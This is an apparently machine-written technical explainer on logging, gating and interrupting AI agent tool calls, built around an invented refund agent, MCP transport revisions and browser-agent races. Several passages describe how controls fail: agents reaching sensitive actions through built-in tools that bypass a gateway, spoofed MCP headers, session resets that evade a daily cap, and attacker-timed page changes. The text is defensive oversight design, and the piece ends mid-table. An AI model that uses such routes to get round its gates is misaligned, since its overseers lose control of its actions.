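# Architectures for logging, gating and interrupting AI agent actions

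## How an agent acts, and what overseeing its actions requires

An AI agent is a language model that a program, called the harness, runs in a loop. The model picks an action, receives the result, and then picks the next action. The model itself only produces text. The harness reads that text, and when it finds a request such as "refund 60 euros on order 4417", it either carries the request out or forwards it to a system that can. Engineers call such a request a tool call. It gives the name of a tool and the arguments for it in a fixed format. The change it makes in the world, such as a payment, a deletion or an email, is its side effect.

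Overseeing an agent's actions means being able to record its tool calls, refuse them, and stop the agent partway through a series of them. The case for putting checks outside the model, on the path a tool call takes, is that models vary widely in how often they refuse actions they shouldn't take. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) tested 15 language models on eight attack scenarios. Among the fully evaluated models, refusal rates ranged from 38% to 100%, and the most expensive model refused half of the attacks. The exact percentages shouldn't carry much weight, because the paper is a single-author preprint that tests only a few scenarios and offers its own gateway as the remedy. Even so, a shop can hardly rely on a safeguard that varies this much between models to protect its payments. What checks outside the model can do depends on how the programs along the tool call's path connect to each other.

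### The refund agent

An invented online shop, used as the example from here on, runs an agent that answers customer complaints. The agent's `issue_refund` tool takes an order number and an amount, and sends money back through the shop's payment provider. A typical refund is 60 euros. The agent may issue refunds of up to 100 euros on its own, but larger ones need a staff member's approval. Refunds are also capped at a total of 500 euros a day.

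Eight refunds of 60 euros come to 480, and a ninth would take the day's total to 540. The ninth call differs from the eighth only in its order number and is below the 100-euro limit, so nobody can tell from the call alone that it breaks a rule.

### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The same steps fit the refund agent:

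1. A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken. The harness assembles a prompt from the shop's instructions, the list of available tools and the customer's message, and sends it to the model.
2. The model generates a reply. This is either a message for the customer, which ends the loop, or a tool call. Here it is a call to `issue_refund` with the order number and the amount, 60.
3. The harness receives the call. No money has moved yet; the refund is still a piece of text in the harness's memory.
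4. The harness passes the call to a client, the component that handles the connection to one tool server, and the client sends it.
5. The server carries the call out by instructing the payment provider to return 60 euros. This is the side effect.
6. The result ("refunded 60 euros, reference 8812") travels back to the harness, which appends it to the conversation and queries the model again.

Codex gives every tool call an identifier and stores the tool's output under the same identifier, so a result can later be matched to its request. Bolin adds that an agent could make hundreds of calls before it writes its closing message and returns control to the person. An employee who reads only the closing messages therefore sees only the model's account of its actions.

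The words "client" and "server" in steps 4 and 5 follow the usage of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard by which agent programs find and call tools. MCP calls the harness the "host". According to the Model Context Protocol architecture description, the host's duties include creating the clients, controlling their permissions, enforcing security policy and consent, and handling the user's authorization decisions. A tool server can't easily verify that a harness does any of this. The harness's own protections, in turn, may not cover the server's tools. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox, which restricts the files and network addresses that commands can reach, covers only Codex's own shell tool, and that tools from MCP servers must enforce their own guardrails. If the shop's harness vendor assumes that the refund server checks the 100-euro limit, and the server's developer assumes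 that the harness does, then nobody checks it.

### Three links and the connections they use

Messages in this loop travel between the person and the harness, between the harness and the model, and between the harness and the tool. Each of these links can use a different kind of connection, and three kinds are common.

Ordinary web traffic over HTTP follows a request-response pattern, in which the client sends a request and the server sends one reply, ending the exchange. The server cannot start an exchange, so if it needs something from the client, it has to put its question in a reply, and the client may not send another request to answer it.

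A streamed response starts with the same kind of request, but the server keeps the response open and sends it in pieces. The usual format on the web is server-sent events (SSE). Codex receives model output this way, as a series of small events that carry fragments of text, followed by an event that marks the end. The stream runs only from server to client, so the client must send a separate request to add anything while it runs.

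A WebSocket begins as an HTTP request and becomes a channel on which either side can send messages at any time until one closes it. In OpenAI's *WebSocket mode*, for example, a client can send new instructions while the model is still generating a response. Two programs on the same machine can exchange messages in much the same way without a network, over standard input and output ("stdio").

Codex shows how the choice can differ by link. *Unlocking the Codex harness* (Chen, 2026) describes a two-way channel between person and harness that uses JSON-RPC, a message format in which each request carries a method name, parameters and an identifier that the reply repeats. When the agent needs an approval, the harness sends a request to the person's program and pauses until it receives "allow" or "deny". The channel runs over stdio by default, with WebSocket as another option, according to OpenAI's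 *Codex App Server* documentation. In the browser version, the web page communicates with OpenAI's servers over HTTP and SSE, and the work runs on the server, so it continues when a tab closes or a network drops. This is convenient for long tasks, but it also means that a person can't stop the agent by closing the window.

The connection between harness and model changed within a few months. In January 2026, Bolin described separate HTTP requests that each contained the entire conversation so far. If every step adds about the same amount of text, a run of 20 steps sends 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 portions of text, compared with 20 if the server kept the earlier text. In April, Yu and Nathan (2026) reported in *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API* that Codex had moved most of this traffic to WebSockets. The server now holds the previous response in memory while the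 connection lasts, and the harness sends only what is new. OpenAI reports that runs with 20 or more tool calls finish up to roughly 40% faster. Other providers have adopted the same design, as in xAI's *WebSocket Mode*.

The link between harness and tool changed in the opposite direction. In its July 2026 revision, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project replaced a two-way, session-based protocol with one that uses self-contained requests (Model Context Protocol, 2026). MCP governs only this link and, according to its documentation, "does not dictate how AI applications use LLMs".

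So asking whether an agent "uses a persistent connection" makes little sense without asking which components it connects. A WebSocket between the harness and the model does not let anyone halt a refund that is already on its way to the payment server.

### What logging, auditing, gating and interrupting need

Logging means recording events as the system runs, and it has to be done from a position where the action is visible. A log on the link to the model contains the refund the model proposed, along with any proposals the harness later refused. It may also contain some of the model's reasoning, though in Codex the harness holds only a readable summary and an encrypted block that it can send back to OpenAI but can't read. A log on the link to the tool contains the call that went out and the result that came back. Neither log shows whether the 60 euros reached the customer, which has to be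 checked in the payment provider's books.

Auditing is checking by someone other than whoever keeps the log, such as the shop's accountant or a regulator. The auditor needs a record that is complete and well protected enough to rely on. Kodathala's gateway, a server that stands between agents and tools, links each log entry to the one before it with a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint of the data), so a changed entry no longer matches the ones after it. Kodathala acknowledges in the preprint that someone with enough access to rewrite the whole database can recompute every hash, and nobody will notice unless a copy of the latest one is stored elsewhere. The shop's log can't serve as an audit trail if the refund agent's own machine can edit it.

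Gating means checking a call and then allowing, holding or refusing it, and the check must come before the side effect. For the refund agent, it must happen between step 3, when the harness has the call, and step 5, when the server pays. The gate must also cover every route to the side effect. Kodathala tested two agent harnesses whose built-in shell, file and web tools stayed on alongside an external gateway, and the model performed the sensitive action with the built-in tools without ever calling the gateway. The shop would have the same problem if its agent also had a command line and the payment provider's password, because the agent could then pay out money without passing even a perfect check on `issue_refund`. The gate also needs the information each rule depends on. The amount in the call is enough to apply the 100-euro limit, but the daily cap also requires the total the agent has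 already paid out.

Interrupting means sending a signal from outside the agent to stop or redirect it while it works. The signal needs a path into the system and a component that will act on it. Suppose an employee presses "stop" just after the model has proposed a refund. If the harness checks for the signal before step 4, the refund never goes out. A second later, the server may already be contacting the payment provider. The harness can then stop waiting for the answer, but the 60 euros will still go out unless the server also accepts a stop signal and acts on it in time. Sending the message to the model wouldn't help, since the model gets new text only when the harness next queries it. OpenAI's feature for adding instructions mid-response has a similar limit. It applies the new instructions to what comes after the work already completed, so it can redirect an agent but can't undo that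 work.

A gate checks every call whether or not anyone is watching, while an interrupt depends on somebody quickly noticing a problem, usually from a log. If each refund takes about a second, an agent will have issued dozens by the time an employee notices a minute later.

### Connection, session and application state

Discussions of these designs often conflate three properties that can vary independently. The first is whether the connection stays open between messages. The second is whether the protocol keeps a session, meaning that the server retains information about a client between requests under rules the protocol defines. The third is whether the application keeps its own state, such as a shopping basket, an open browser window or the day's refund total.

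*Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal that removed sessions from MCP, uses a shopping basket to show how state can persist without a session. The agent calls a tool named `create_basket`, and the server returns an identifier, `bsk_a1b2c3`, known as a handle. The agent then passes the handle as an ordinary argument when it calls `add_item` to add a pair of shoes, and again when it calls `checkout`. The connection can close after every call and the protocol keeps no state, but the basket remains available because the shop's server stores it and the agent has its handle. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP, describes a cart as "an order in progress, not a connection detail". UCP, a specification for commerce by agents, uses the same pattern: creating a cart returns an id, and every later call to read, change or cancel the cart must include that id.

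OpenAI's WebSocket mode can tie conversation state much more closely to a single connection. The server keeps recent state in that connection's memory, which is lost when the connection closes, after 60 minutes at most. A customer who has let OpenAI store the responses can continue from the last one on a new connection, but otherwise must resend the full context. Earlier versions of MCP allowed a session without a permanently open connection. The client sent separate HTTP requests, each with a session identifier that linked it to the server's memory.

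That memory was a poor place to keep anything important, because the specification never defined when a session began or ended. Alexander reports that ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, most desktop programs opened one at launch and kept it until they quit, and web clients typically opened one per page load. Almost no clients resumed an old session after a disconnect. Where session state did seem to work, the server was usually running locally over stdio and kept its memory for as long as its process ran.

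Handles avoid this and are more flexible. Several agents shopping for the same order can share one basket while each uses its own browser, which no single session boundary allows. The Model Context Protocol (2026) describes handles as often more powerful than session state because the model can see them and pass them between tools, but it bases this on its maintainers' experience and gives no measurements. An agent can also lose a handle when its harness replaces a long conversation with a summary. If the summary leaves out `bsk_a1b2c3`, the basket still exists but the agent can no longer refer to it.

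For the refund agent, this distinction determines whether the daily cap works. Suppose the server keeps the running total in a session. If the client opens a new session for each call, every refund starts from a total of zero, so the ninth refund of the day and any later ones go through. If the client opens one session per launch, the cap holds until someone restarts the program. The shop therefore has to keep the total as application state, stored under its own account and the date, so that the total doesn't depend on how or how often the agent connects.

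## Self-contained requests and persistent channels on the wire

MCP launched in November 2024 with one transport for tool servers on the same machine and another for servers reached over a network. The maintainers have redesigned the network transport twice since then. To refund 60 euros on order 4417, a model writes the same tool name and arguments under every version. The versions differ in how many messages the client and server must exchange before the refund, which of them may start an exchange, and how much information about the call is available to a program between them.

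### A tool server on the same machine

Many early users of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) ran everything on their own computers, according to protocol maintainers Van Gent and Smith (2025) in *Exploring the Future of MCP Transports*. In that setup, the client starts the refund server as a child process and writes the call, as JSON text, to the server's standard input. The server returns the result on its standard output. The specification allows only valid protocol messages on that output, so the server has to send its logs elsewhere, usually to a separate error stream. To finish, the client closes the input and ends the process.

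Either side can write at any moment. If the refund server has to determine which of two cards to credit, it sends a question through the same pipe and holds the refund until the reply comes. The server process serves only one client, so after an opening handshake neither side has to identify itself again. Because nothing sits between the two sides, a shop that wants to inspect refunds on this link has to insert its own program, which starts the real server and relays each message.

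### From two addresses to one

The first network version recreated this pipe with two HTTP exchanges. The client opened an SSE stream, and the server's first event gave an address for the client's messages. The client then posted the refund call to that address, and the server returned the result on the stream instead of in the reply to the post. If the stream dropped while the payment provider was still working, the server had no other way to return the result. Cloudflare's *The next generation of MCP* (2026) traces the design to MCP's origins as a local protocol, whose stateful connection worked well on one machine but suited web infrastructure poorly.

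In March 2025 the maintainers replaced this with Streamable HTTP, which uses a single address. The client posts each message there, and the server replies with either one JSON object or an SSE stream that ends in the result. Much of the old two-way channel remained as optional features, which the Model Context Protocol transport page lists under earlier revisions. A server could assign a session identifier for the client to send with every later request. A client could open an extra stream to receive messages initiated by the server, and the server could send its own requests on a stream. After a dropped connection, the client could name the last event it had received and resume from there.

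The client needed three posts to request the first refund of a session. It sent `initialize` with its protocol version and its capabilities, meaning the optional features it supports. After the server answered, the client confirmed with `initialized` and then sent the refund request. This handshake was compulsory, but the Agentic AI Foundation notes that the server could choose whether to assign a session identifier.

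Servers that did assign a session ID ran into trouble once they needed more than one machine. A busy service runs several identical copies, called instances, behind a load balancer, which sends each request to one of them. If instance A created the session and the load balancer sends the refund to instance B, B has no record of the session and can't continue it. The operator can configure the load balancer to send everything from one client to the same instance, a technique called sticky routing. That works until A crashes, and it prevents newly started instances from taking over clients already tied to A. Alternatively, the operator can keep all sessions in a shared database, but then they have another system to run, and every request depends on it.

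Slow tools caused a different problem. According to an October 2025 proposal on the Model Context Protocol site, a server was not allowed to close the connection while it was still computing a result, so it might have to hold one open for a long time. Under the proposal, the server would send an event identifier at the start of the stream and could then disconnect, and the client could reconnect later to get the result. The maintainers accepted the proposal, but nine months later they removed the resumption mechanism it depended on.

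### The revision of 28 July 2026

In the July revision the maintainers dropped the handshake and the session together. The refund can now be the first message the client sends, and any instance can answer it. Here are the old and new requests, shortened:

| Part of the request | November 2025 revision | July 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Address | `POST /mcp` | `POST /mcp` |
| Version header | `MCP-Protocol-Version: 2025-11-25` | `MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28` |
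| Session header | `Mcp-Session-Id: 1868a90c` | none |
| Operation header | none | `Mcp-Method: tools/call` |
| Tool header | none | `Mcp-Name: issue_refund` |
| Operation, in the body | `"method": "tools/call"` | `"method": "tools/call"` |
| Tool, in the body | `"name": "issue_refund"` | `"name": "issue_refund"` |
| Arguments, in the body | `{"order": 4417, "amount": 60}` | `{"order": 4417, "amount": 60}` |
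| Metadata, in the body | none required | `_meta`, with protocol version, client capabilities and client name |

Every request now carries in its `_meta` field the information that the client used to send once in the handshake. The version and capabilities are required, but the Model Context Protocol changelog only recommends that clients identify themselves, so a server can't rely on receiving a name. The field can also hold identifiers that link one call's records across programs. A client can send `server/discover` to learn what a server offers before calling it. Every server must support this request, but clients don't have to use it. If the client and server have no version in common for a request, the server returns an error listing the versions it supports.

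The `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name` headers repeat information from the body. The maintainers made them compulsory so that a load balancer or gateway can read them as plain text without parsing JSON. However, an attacker who controls the client could write `check_order` in the header and `issue_refund` in the body. A gateway that reads only headers would let the request through, and a server that didn't compare the two would issue the refund. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* therefore requires a server that processes the body to compare them and reject any mismatch. Older versions of the protocol didn't require this comparison, so the Model Context Protocol transport page advises gateways that enforce policy on headers to check the version header too, and to refuse requests whose version is too old or missing.

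A tool's developer can also mark individual arguments in the tool's description to have them copied into headers. HTTP clients must copy the marked arguments, but stdio clients may ignore the marks. Only text, whole numbers and true-or-false values can be copied, so the shop couldn't copy an amount that its tool defines as a decimal number, such as 59.90. If the tool took amounts in cents, the client would send a header like `Mcp-Param-Amount-Cents: 6000`, and a gateway could apply the 100-euro limit without opening the body.

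Under the final Model Context Protocol specification, servers can no longer start an exchange. They can send only responses and one-way notifications. A server that needs a person's answer has to end the request by asking for that answer, and the client repeats the request with the answer attached.

To learn of changes at the server, the client sends a separate `subscriptions/listen` request naming the kinds of change it should be notified of, such as changes to the list of tools. The server acknowledges the request and keeps the response open, adding a notification whenever such a change occurs. This is the one kind of long-lived connection MCP has kept, and it runs only from server to client. Since hours can pass without a notification, the maintainers encourage servers to send an empty comment line now and then so that programs along the route don't close the idle connection. Refunds don't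 depend on this stream, and progress reports on a refund are sent on the response to that refund request instead. A client can also do without the stream, because servers now attach a lifetime in milliseconds to their lists and the client can request a list again when it expires.

The maintainers also removed the ability to resume a broken stream. If the network fails after the refund has gone out, the client loses the response and has to resend the call under a new request identifier, which can pay the customer twice unless the server recognises the repeat. To support resumption, the server had to keep events it had already sent in storage that any instance the client reconnected to could reach. The operator no longer needs that storage, but the tool's developer now has to handle repeated calls.

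Old and new versions will coexist for some time, so a company that connects to several suppliers' tool servers should expect more than one of these formats on its network. A client that supports both can try the modern request first and fall back to `initialize` if the server's error doesn't look like a modern one. The Model Context Protocol project released matching libraries in TypeScript, Python, Go and C# on the same day, but acknowledged that developers who had relied on session identifiers would have some migration work. The two-address design of 2024 is deprecated, and its users have a year to move.

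### Channels that stay open

Over the same period, harnesses have moved towards persistent connections to the model, such as the WebSocket mode that OpenAI uses for Codex. Speech is an even stronger reason to keep a connection open. OpenAI's Realtime interface and Google's Live API let a program send microphone audio in small pieces while it receives the model's speech, so a user can interrupt the model by talking over it. Google's Agent Development Kit, an open-source toolkit for building agents, extends this to agents that use tools. While the agent is running, the application puts the user's text or audio into a queue and receives a stream of events.

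If the refund agent answered the shop's telephone, it might start to say it will refund 60 euros for the lamp, and the customer might interrupt to say that only the shade was broken. On a two-way channel, the correction reaches the model provider while the model is still producing speech. With separate requests, the harness would have to abandon the response in progress and send a new request with the correction. In both cases, the refund still goes over the tool link, and the harness can hold it until the customer has finished speaking.

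### What a program on the route can read

A middlebox is any program on the route that reads or forwards traffic, such as a load balancer, firewall or gateway. Most of this traffic is encrypted, so a middlebox can read the contents only if the operator has set it up to decrypt them. This applies to both HTTP requests and WebSockets.

Once a middlebox has decrypted a refund call in the July 2026 version, it can read the protocol version, the operation and the tool from the headers without looking at the body. The result comes back in the reply to the same request, so matching the two takes no extra work. The session-based version also used separate requests, but their headers didn't name the tool. Van Gent and Smith report that early operators' complaints included having to parse whole JSON messages just to route them.

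With a WebSocket, the middlebox sees one HTTP request asking to open the channel and one reply agreeing to it. Everything after that arrives in frames. A frame's header states its length and whether it holds text, binary data or a control signal such as "close", but it has no field for an operation or a tool. To find a refund among the frames, the middlebox must:

1. Undo the masking, a simple scrambling that the client applies to each frame with a key included in that frame.
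2. Join the pieces if the sender split a message over several frames.
3. Decompress the message if both ends agreed on compression. Compressed messages may refer back to earlier ones, so a middlebox that restarts in the middle of a connection may be unable to read the rest.
4. Parse the message and work out from the application's own format whether it is a tool call.
5. Remember the call's identifier until a message with the matching result arrives, with any number of unrelated messages in between.

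A gateway can do all of this if it accepts the client's connection itself and opens a second one to the server. But it then has to parse each application's message format and keep state for every open channel. Refusing a call also takes more care. Over HTTP, the gateway returns an error for that request. On a shared channel, it has to either remove the message from the flow and send an error in the server's place, or close the connection and interrupt everything else using it.

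Middleboxes may still have to handle streams when requests are self-contained, because a server can answer a single call with an SSE stream. Some proxies buffer responses, which would delay progress reports, so the specification recommends a header that instructs them to forward events immediately.

### Scaling and failure

Operators had practical reasons to want the July revision. Van Gent and Smith report that stateful connections had become a bottleneck for enterprise deployments with millions of requests a day, and that developers of small, simple tools often had to manage complex storage just to support an exchange of a few messages. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), a server that used to need sticky routing, a shared session store and inspection of message bodies at the gateway can now run behind a plain load balancer. AWS's *MCP went stateless* makes much the same case to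 customers and adds that they can also retire custom monitoring equipment. Google helped prepare the change as a co-founder of the working group on transports, and also promotes it in *Scaling AI agent infrastructure with the MCP stateless updates*.

ITmedia's *MCPは「AIとツールをつなぐ」で止まらない 共同開発者が語ったこれまでとこれから*, a Japanese trade-press report, puts Claude's tool calls through MCP-compatible connectors at over 1.2 billion a month in early 2026. That averages roughly 460 a second. Agentic AI Foundation's *Stateless* reports that Google's open-source database toolbox handled more than 20 million calls in one month.

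The old handshake added to such loads. *Connecting Context* (Smith, 2026) reports that only about 1% of the traffic at the MCP server run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools, was tool calls. About 2% of the connections that clients opened with `initialize` went on to make more than one call. Sessions suited these clients poorly, because the protocol prepared both sides for a long conversation and most clients made one call or none. The figures come from a single public server, which many people may connect to and then hardly use, and they don't show that the handshake caused all the other traffic.

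Recovery from failure is also simpler with self-contained requests. If an instance crashes between the fourth refund and the fifth, the load balancer sends the fifth to another instance, which has nothing to rebuild. A crash during a refund affects the calls the instance was handling at the time. When a process that holds persistent channels crashes, every connected client has to reconnect, and any state held only in memory is lost.

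Almost all of this testimony comes from companies that host MCP servers or sell services around them, and it contains few measurements. Model Context Protocol published supportive statements from 17 people with the release. The only speed gain they reported was 25% for a software package from the company Manufact, which credits a new library that separates client code from server code. No one reported how much less a stateless server costs to run or how much less often it fails. The argument about load balancers doesn't depend on such figures, because an instance that needs no memory of earlier requests can handle any request, and operators had been running ordinary web services this way for decades.

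Some servers already ran without sessions before July. Supabase, which hosts databases, ran its MCP server this way, so it couldn't easily ask a user to confirm an expensive or destructive action. The two-way design offered that check only to servers that kept sessions, while the revised, stateless protocol made it available to Supabase as well.

### Steering, latency and news from the server

In August, less than a month after the release, MCP's maintainers described its gaps in a roadmap (Model Context Protocol, 2026). They wrote that modern agentic workloads "no longer fit the standard request-and-response pattern", and mentioned longer-running loops, servers that send results in pieces, and the need to steer work while it is under way. David Soria Parra, one of MCP's inventors, made a similar point in a talk on 10 September. ITmedia reports that he called sending a request and receiving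 a result too simple a model for agents that work on their own for long periods, and that he described jobs lasting hours, weeks or even months.

Neither statement proposes bringing back sessions. The roadmap lists webhooks and other server-initiated events as the next work, alongside the Tasks extension, which lets a client check on a long job through separate requests. So the maintainers' complaint is about the messages MCP defines, and they plan to add new messages on top of the stateless core.

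Latency is a weaker reason to use a persistent channel on the tool link than on the model link. Codex gained speed from WebSockets by not resending its conversation, but a refund call contains no conversation, so there is little to save. HTTP clients can also send many requests over one network connection instead of setting up a new one for every call. The metadata repeated in each request adds perhaps a few hundred bytes. A tool that exchanges audio or dozens of small updates a second would benefit more from an open channel.

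Steering can also happen on a link other than the tool link. An employee who wants the refund agent to stop offering full refunds for scratched lamps needs to reach the harness, not the payment server. Steering on the tool link is useful when the tool itself does long work that can be adjusted as it runs, for example when a server-side agent spends an hour reconciling accounts.

The case for updates from the server is stronger. *The dream of real-time MCP (and what stands in the way)* (Shapiro, 2026) describes an agent that restocks an online shop and edits its product descriptions. When a person starts editing one of the products, the agent learns of this from an event, waits until the person has finished and then continues. Without the event, it would have overwritten the person's text. Shapiro's employer, Sanity, sells the content system in the demonstration, so the example also promotes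 its product. But the problem is real, and the refund agent has it too. If an employee is settling order 4417 by hand, an agent that checked the order's status a minute earlier may refund it a second time.

The agent could ask for the order's status again just before it pays, and for refunds it should, because an event may arrive late or get lost. Asking about every open order every second would produce a lot of traffic and little new information. Events are therefore useful as a signal to check again, but the payment server still has to check the order's current state before it sends money.

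### Changes since August 2026

The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol have since adopted a design for such events. The protocol's index of proposals lists an Events Extension, created on 5 October 2026, as final. Shapiro still called it a draft on 30 October, so they probably adopted it after that, unless his article was out of date. The extension is optional and works only when both the client and the server support it.

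*Add Events design sketch proposal* (pja-ant, 2026), an early version of the idea, describes polling, push and webhooks as ways to deliver an event. With polling, the client asks at intervals. With push, the server sends events as they occur over a stream the client keeps open. With a webhook, the client registers an address in advance and the server sends an HTTP request to it when something happens. Polling and webhooks both use self-contained requests, so a server can report events promptly without a persistent channel to each client. OpenAI's *MCP Events* already gives developers instructions for event subscriptions and webhook delivery.

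To receive webhooks, the harness or a service acting for it needs an address that the tool server can reach, which is awkward for a program on an employee's laptop. Webhooks can also arrive out of order, whereas a single connection delivers messages in the order they were sent. The Model Context Protocol working group on tasks and events has included ordering guarantees in its scope and wants them to hold on every transport.

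Anthropic's products now contain both approaches. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) announces support for the stateless core across Claude products. Anthropic's *Channels reference* documents a research preview in which an MCP server pushes events into a running session of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A channel can be one-way, carrying monitoring alerts, or two-way, connecting the agent to a chat. Some channels can also forward permission requests so that a person can allow or deny a tool call from elsewhere, but only if the channel has a trusted way to verify who sent a message. Ordinary events raise the same concern, because anyone who can push text into a session can influence what the agent does next.

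The 16 November 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol roadmap moves the target date for the protocol's next full revision from December 2026 to 30 March 2027. In it, the maintainers also warn that tasks, subscriptions and progress notifications could become three separate ways to handle a server that hasn't finished yet, each with its own rules for errors and cancellation. For someone overseeing an agent, that would mean three ways to check whether a job is still running and three ways to stop it.

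In the same roadmap, the maintainers want local servers to use Streamable HTTP over standard input and output, probably with HTTP/2, which can carry many requests at once over one connection. A refund call to a server on the employee's laptop would then have the same form as a call across the internet, but it would still travel through a private pipe that no network gateway can inspect.

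## Tool calls compared with actions on web pages

Many systems have no tool server, so an agent has to use them through a web browser, as an employee would. The harness shows the model a page, the model picks something to click or type, and the harness performs that action in the browser. The refund agent could use either tool calls or the browser, because the shop's staff already have a page for issuing refunds.

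### One refund by two routes

In the browser, the refund of 60 euros on order 4417 might take five actions:

1. Open the page for order 4417.
2. Click "Refund".
3. Type "60" into the amount field.
4. Click "Continue", which opens a confirmation screen.
5. Click "Confirm".

A model acting on a web page needs a current view of the page to choose each action. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes browser agents that read screenshots, structured text, or both. The structured text is often the accessibility tree, a list of the page's buttons, fields and labels that browsers also supply to screen readers. An agent that reads the tree can click an element by its reference, such as `e47`, while one that works from screenshots may have to click at coordinates, such as 812, 440. An agent with a refund tool can issue the whole refund in one call to `issue_refund` with the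 order number and the amount.

Clicks on a web page still differ from other tool calls when they are put into the same format. Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, ran browser agents through an MCP server with 21 tools for operating a browser, so each click was a tool call with a name and arguments. But `browser_click` on `e47` means little to anyone who can't see the page. In *WebTestBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents test web applications, `browser_click` made up roughly 50% to 63% of all calls, and GPT-5.2 averaged about 62 calls per task. Anyone reading such a log later needs a snapshot of the page from just before each click, and the shop's snapshots would also contain customers' names and addresses.

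Rules are also harder to apply to clicks than to tool calls. When the agent clicks "Confirm", the click contains no amount to compare with the 100-euro limit. A gate has to read the amount off the page or keep a record of what the agent typed two actions earlier. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) notes that the accessibility tree gives elements roles and labels, so the browser tools can enforce some safety rules themselves. For instance, the shop could block clicks on any button labelled "Confirm", but this rule would stop working if the button were renamed "Issue refund". If the shop owns the page, it can more reliably check the refund on its own server, because the last click makes the browser send the order number and amount there. The server can then check them exactly as a tool server would. The shop can't do this if the agent works in the payment provider's dashboard, because the shop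 doesn't control that server.

Tool calls and web actions also differ in when a side effect becomes certain. Here only the fifth action moves money, but on another site "Continue" might do it, and the list of clicks doesn't show which action does. After a click, the agent has to interpret a new page, an error banner or a spinning icon, whereas a tool call returns a reply such as "refunded 60 euros, reference 8812". That reply can still be misleading. Bechard and colleagues' agents tried to use a ServiceNow feature that lets an administrator act as another user. They sent a request to what looked like the right address and received the standard success code, but nothing had changed, because the feature depended on cookies in a browser session.

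A browser agent can choose the right action and the harness can still perform it badly. *WebFovea* (2026) reports raising an agent's score on a 100-task evaluation from 31 to 57 in five days, largely by changing how the agent carried out actions. The changes included new tools for filling in fields and for finding and reading text on a page. The developers also doubled the step limit and added retries, so the gain didn't come from better clicking alone. If clicks can miss, a log of what the model requested doesn't reliably show what happened on the page.

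### When the page changes before the click

A click applies to whatever is on the page when it arrives, which may differ from what the model saw. Jiang and colleagues treat this as a case of "time of check to time of use", a long-known kind of security flaw in which a program checks something and then acts on it after it has changed. They write Bind(*a*, *s*) for the element or value that action *a* refers to when the page is in state *s*. With *s_c* for the page when the agent looked and *s_u* for the page when it acts, the flaw occurs when:

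*s_c* ≠ *s_u* and Bind(*a*, *s_c*) ≠ Bind(*a*, *s_u*)

Suppose the refund agent reads a list of complaints and decides to click the third "Refund" button, next to order 4417. If a new complaint arrives at the top while the model is working, the list moves down one row and the click refunds a different customer.

Jiang and colleagues found an everyday example on the Forbes homepage, where an advertisement loads late and covers the spot the agent meant to click. They then built a benchmark with three kinds of change: elements move or disappear behind others, values such as prices change while the buttons stay in place, and time-limited steps such as one-time codes expire. They tested 10 open-source browser agents and report that the flaw is widespread among them. An attacker who controls the page can time such changes deliberately, without tampering with the agent or the browser.

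One way to handle pages that change while the model is working is to record the changes and check that record just before acting. If a relevant change has occurred, the agent drops the action and notifies the user. This shortens the period in which a change could go unnoticed from seconds to roughly a hundred milliseconds. It can't eliminate that period, because browsers don't let an outside program freeze a page while the program decides what to do.

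A tool call that names order 4417 can't act on another order. That order's status can still change after the agent checks it, but the tool's developer can have the server recheck the status and reserve the refund in a single database operation, so that no other refund can be issued in between. The shop could build the same check into the server behind its own web page. When its agent works on someone else's website, the shop has to rely on whatever that site's developers built.

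### Protections built for people

The staff page does more than collect an order number and an amount. Employees must log in, and their accounts may allow refunds but not changes to bank details. The page shows the order's history, including any earlier refund. The confirmation screen gives them a second chance to spot typing mistakes, and the site may slow down anyone who submits forms too quickly.

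If the tool's developer connects `issue_refund` straight to the payment provider under a shared account, all of this disappears. InfoQ (2026) gives two examples of what can follow. If the refund policy behind a tool is out of date, the agent can issue the wrong refund without any error. And if a user's permissions are looser than the business rules, an agent can do things that employees had always known not to do. A refund page might accept 5,000 euros for a lamp, and nobody would notice the missing limit as long as only people used the page.

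The developer can restore these protections and sometimes improve on them. *API Agents vs. GUI Agents* (2025) notes that each programming interface can have its own login, access rules and rate limit, whereas an agent using a graphical interface may reach a destructive control by accident. For the refund agent, the developer could include the order's history in the tool's result, issue credentials that work only for refunds, and split the action into `preview_refund` and `issue_refund`.

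The page's own protections also weaken when an agent does the clicking. A confirmation screen gives a person a moment to reconsider, but an agent treats it as one more page with a button to click unless the harness hands that step to a person. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) explains that Chrome's built-in agent does this for some actions. The agent asks the user before it opens sites on a fixed list of sensitive ones, such as banks, and before it signs in with a saved password. Before purchases, payments and messages it "will try to pause", which is a weaker promise because recognising such a step partly depends on a model's judgement. The agent also lists its steps in a visible work log, and the user can take over or stop it at any time.

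Often no one is watching when an agent makes a tool call. Snowflake's *The Enterprise Guide to MCP Gateways* (2026), a vendor's guide, quotes the software company Atlassian as reporting that MCP calls rose 400% in a quarter with "barely a blip" in people using its applications. The figure is second-hand and comes without absolute numbers. But it is consistent with agents calling tools in the background, where an employee would have no page open on which to notice a strange refund.

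### Success rates and costs

Developers usually choose between tool calls and web page actions by success rate and cost. *Beyond Browsing*, a 2024 paper by Song and colleagues, was an early comparison of the two. According to *Internal APIs Are All You Need* (2026), the earlier paper found that agents with both a browser and programming interfaces (APIs) beat browser-only agents by over 24% on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites.

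More recent studies use newer models and reach less uniform results. Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025), in *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, built four simulated online shops and had agents do the same 91 tasks using either web pages or MCP tools. Lou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool Illusion*, repeated Song's comparison with five models. Bechard and colleagues used 729 tasks in three business systems to compare browser agents, agents with ready-made MCP tools, and agents with only a command line.

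| Study and tasks | Browser agent | Agent with tools or APIs |
|---|---|---|
| Steiner and colleagues, all 91 tasks, average of four models | F1 score 0.67, 291 seconds, $0.52 per task | MCP tools: F1 score 0.75, 62 seconds, $0.27 per task |
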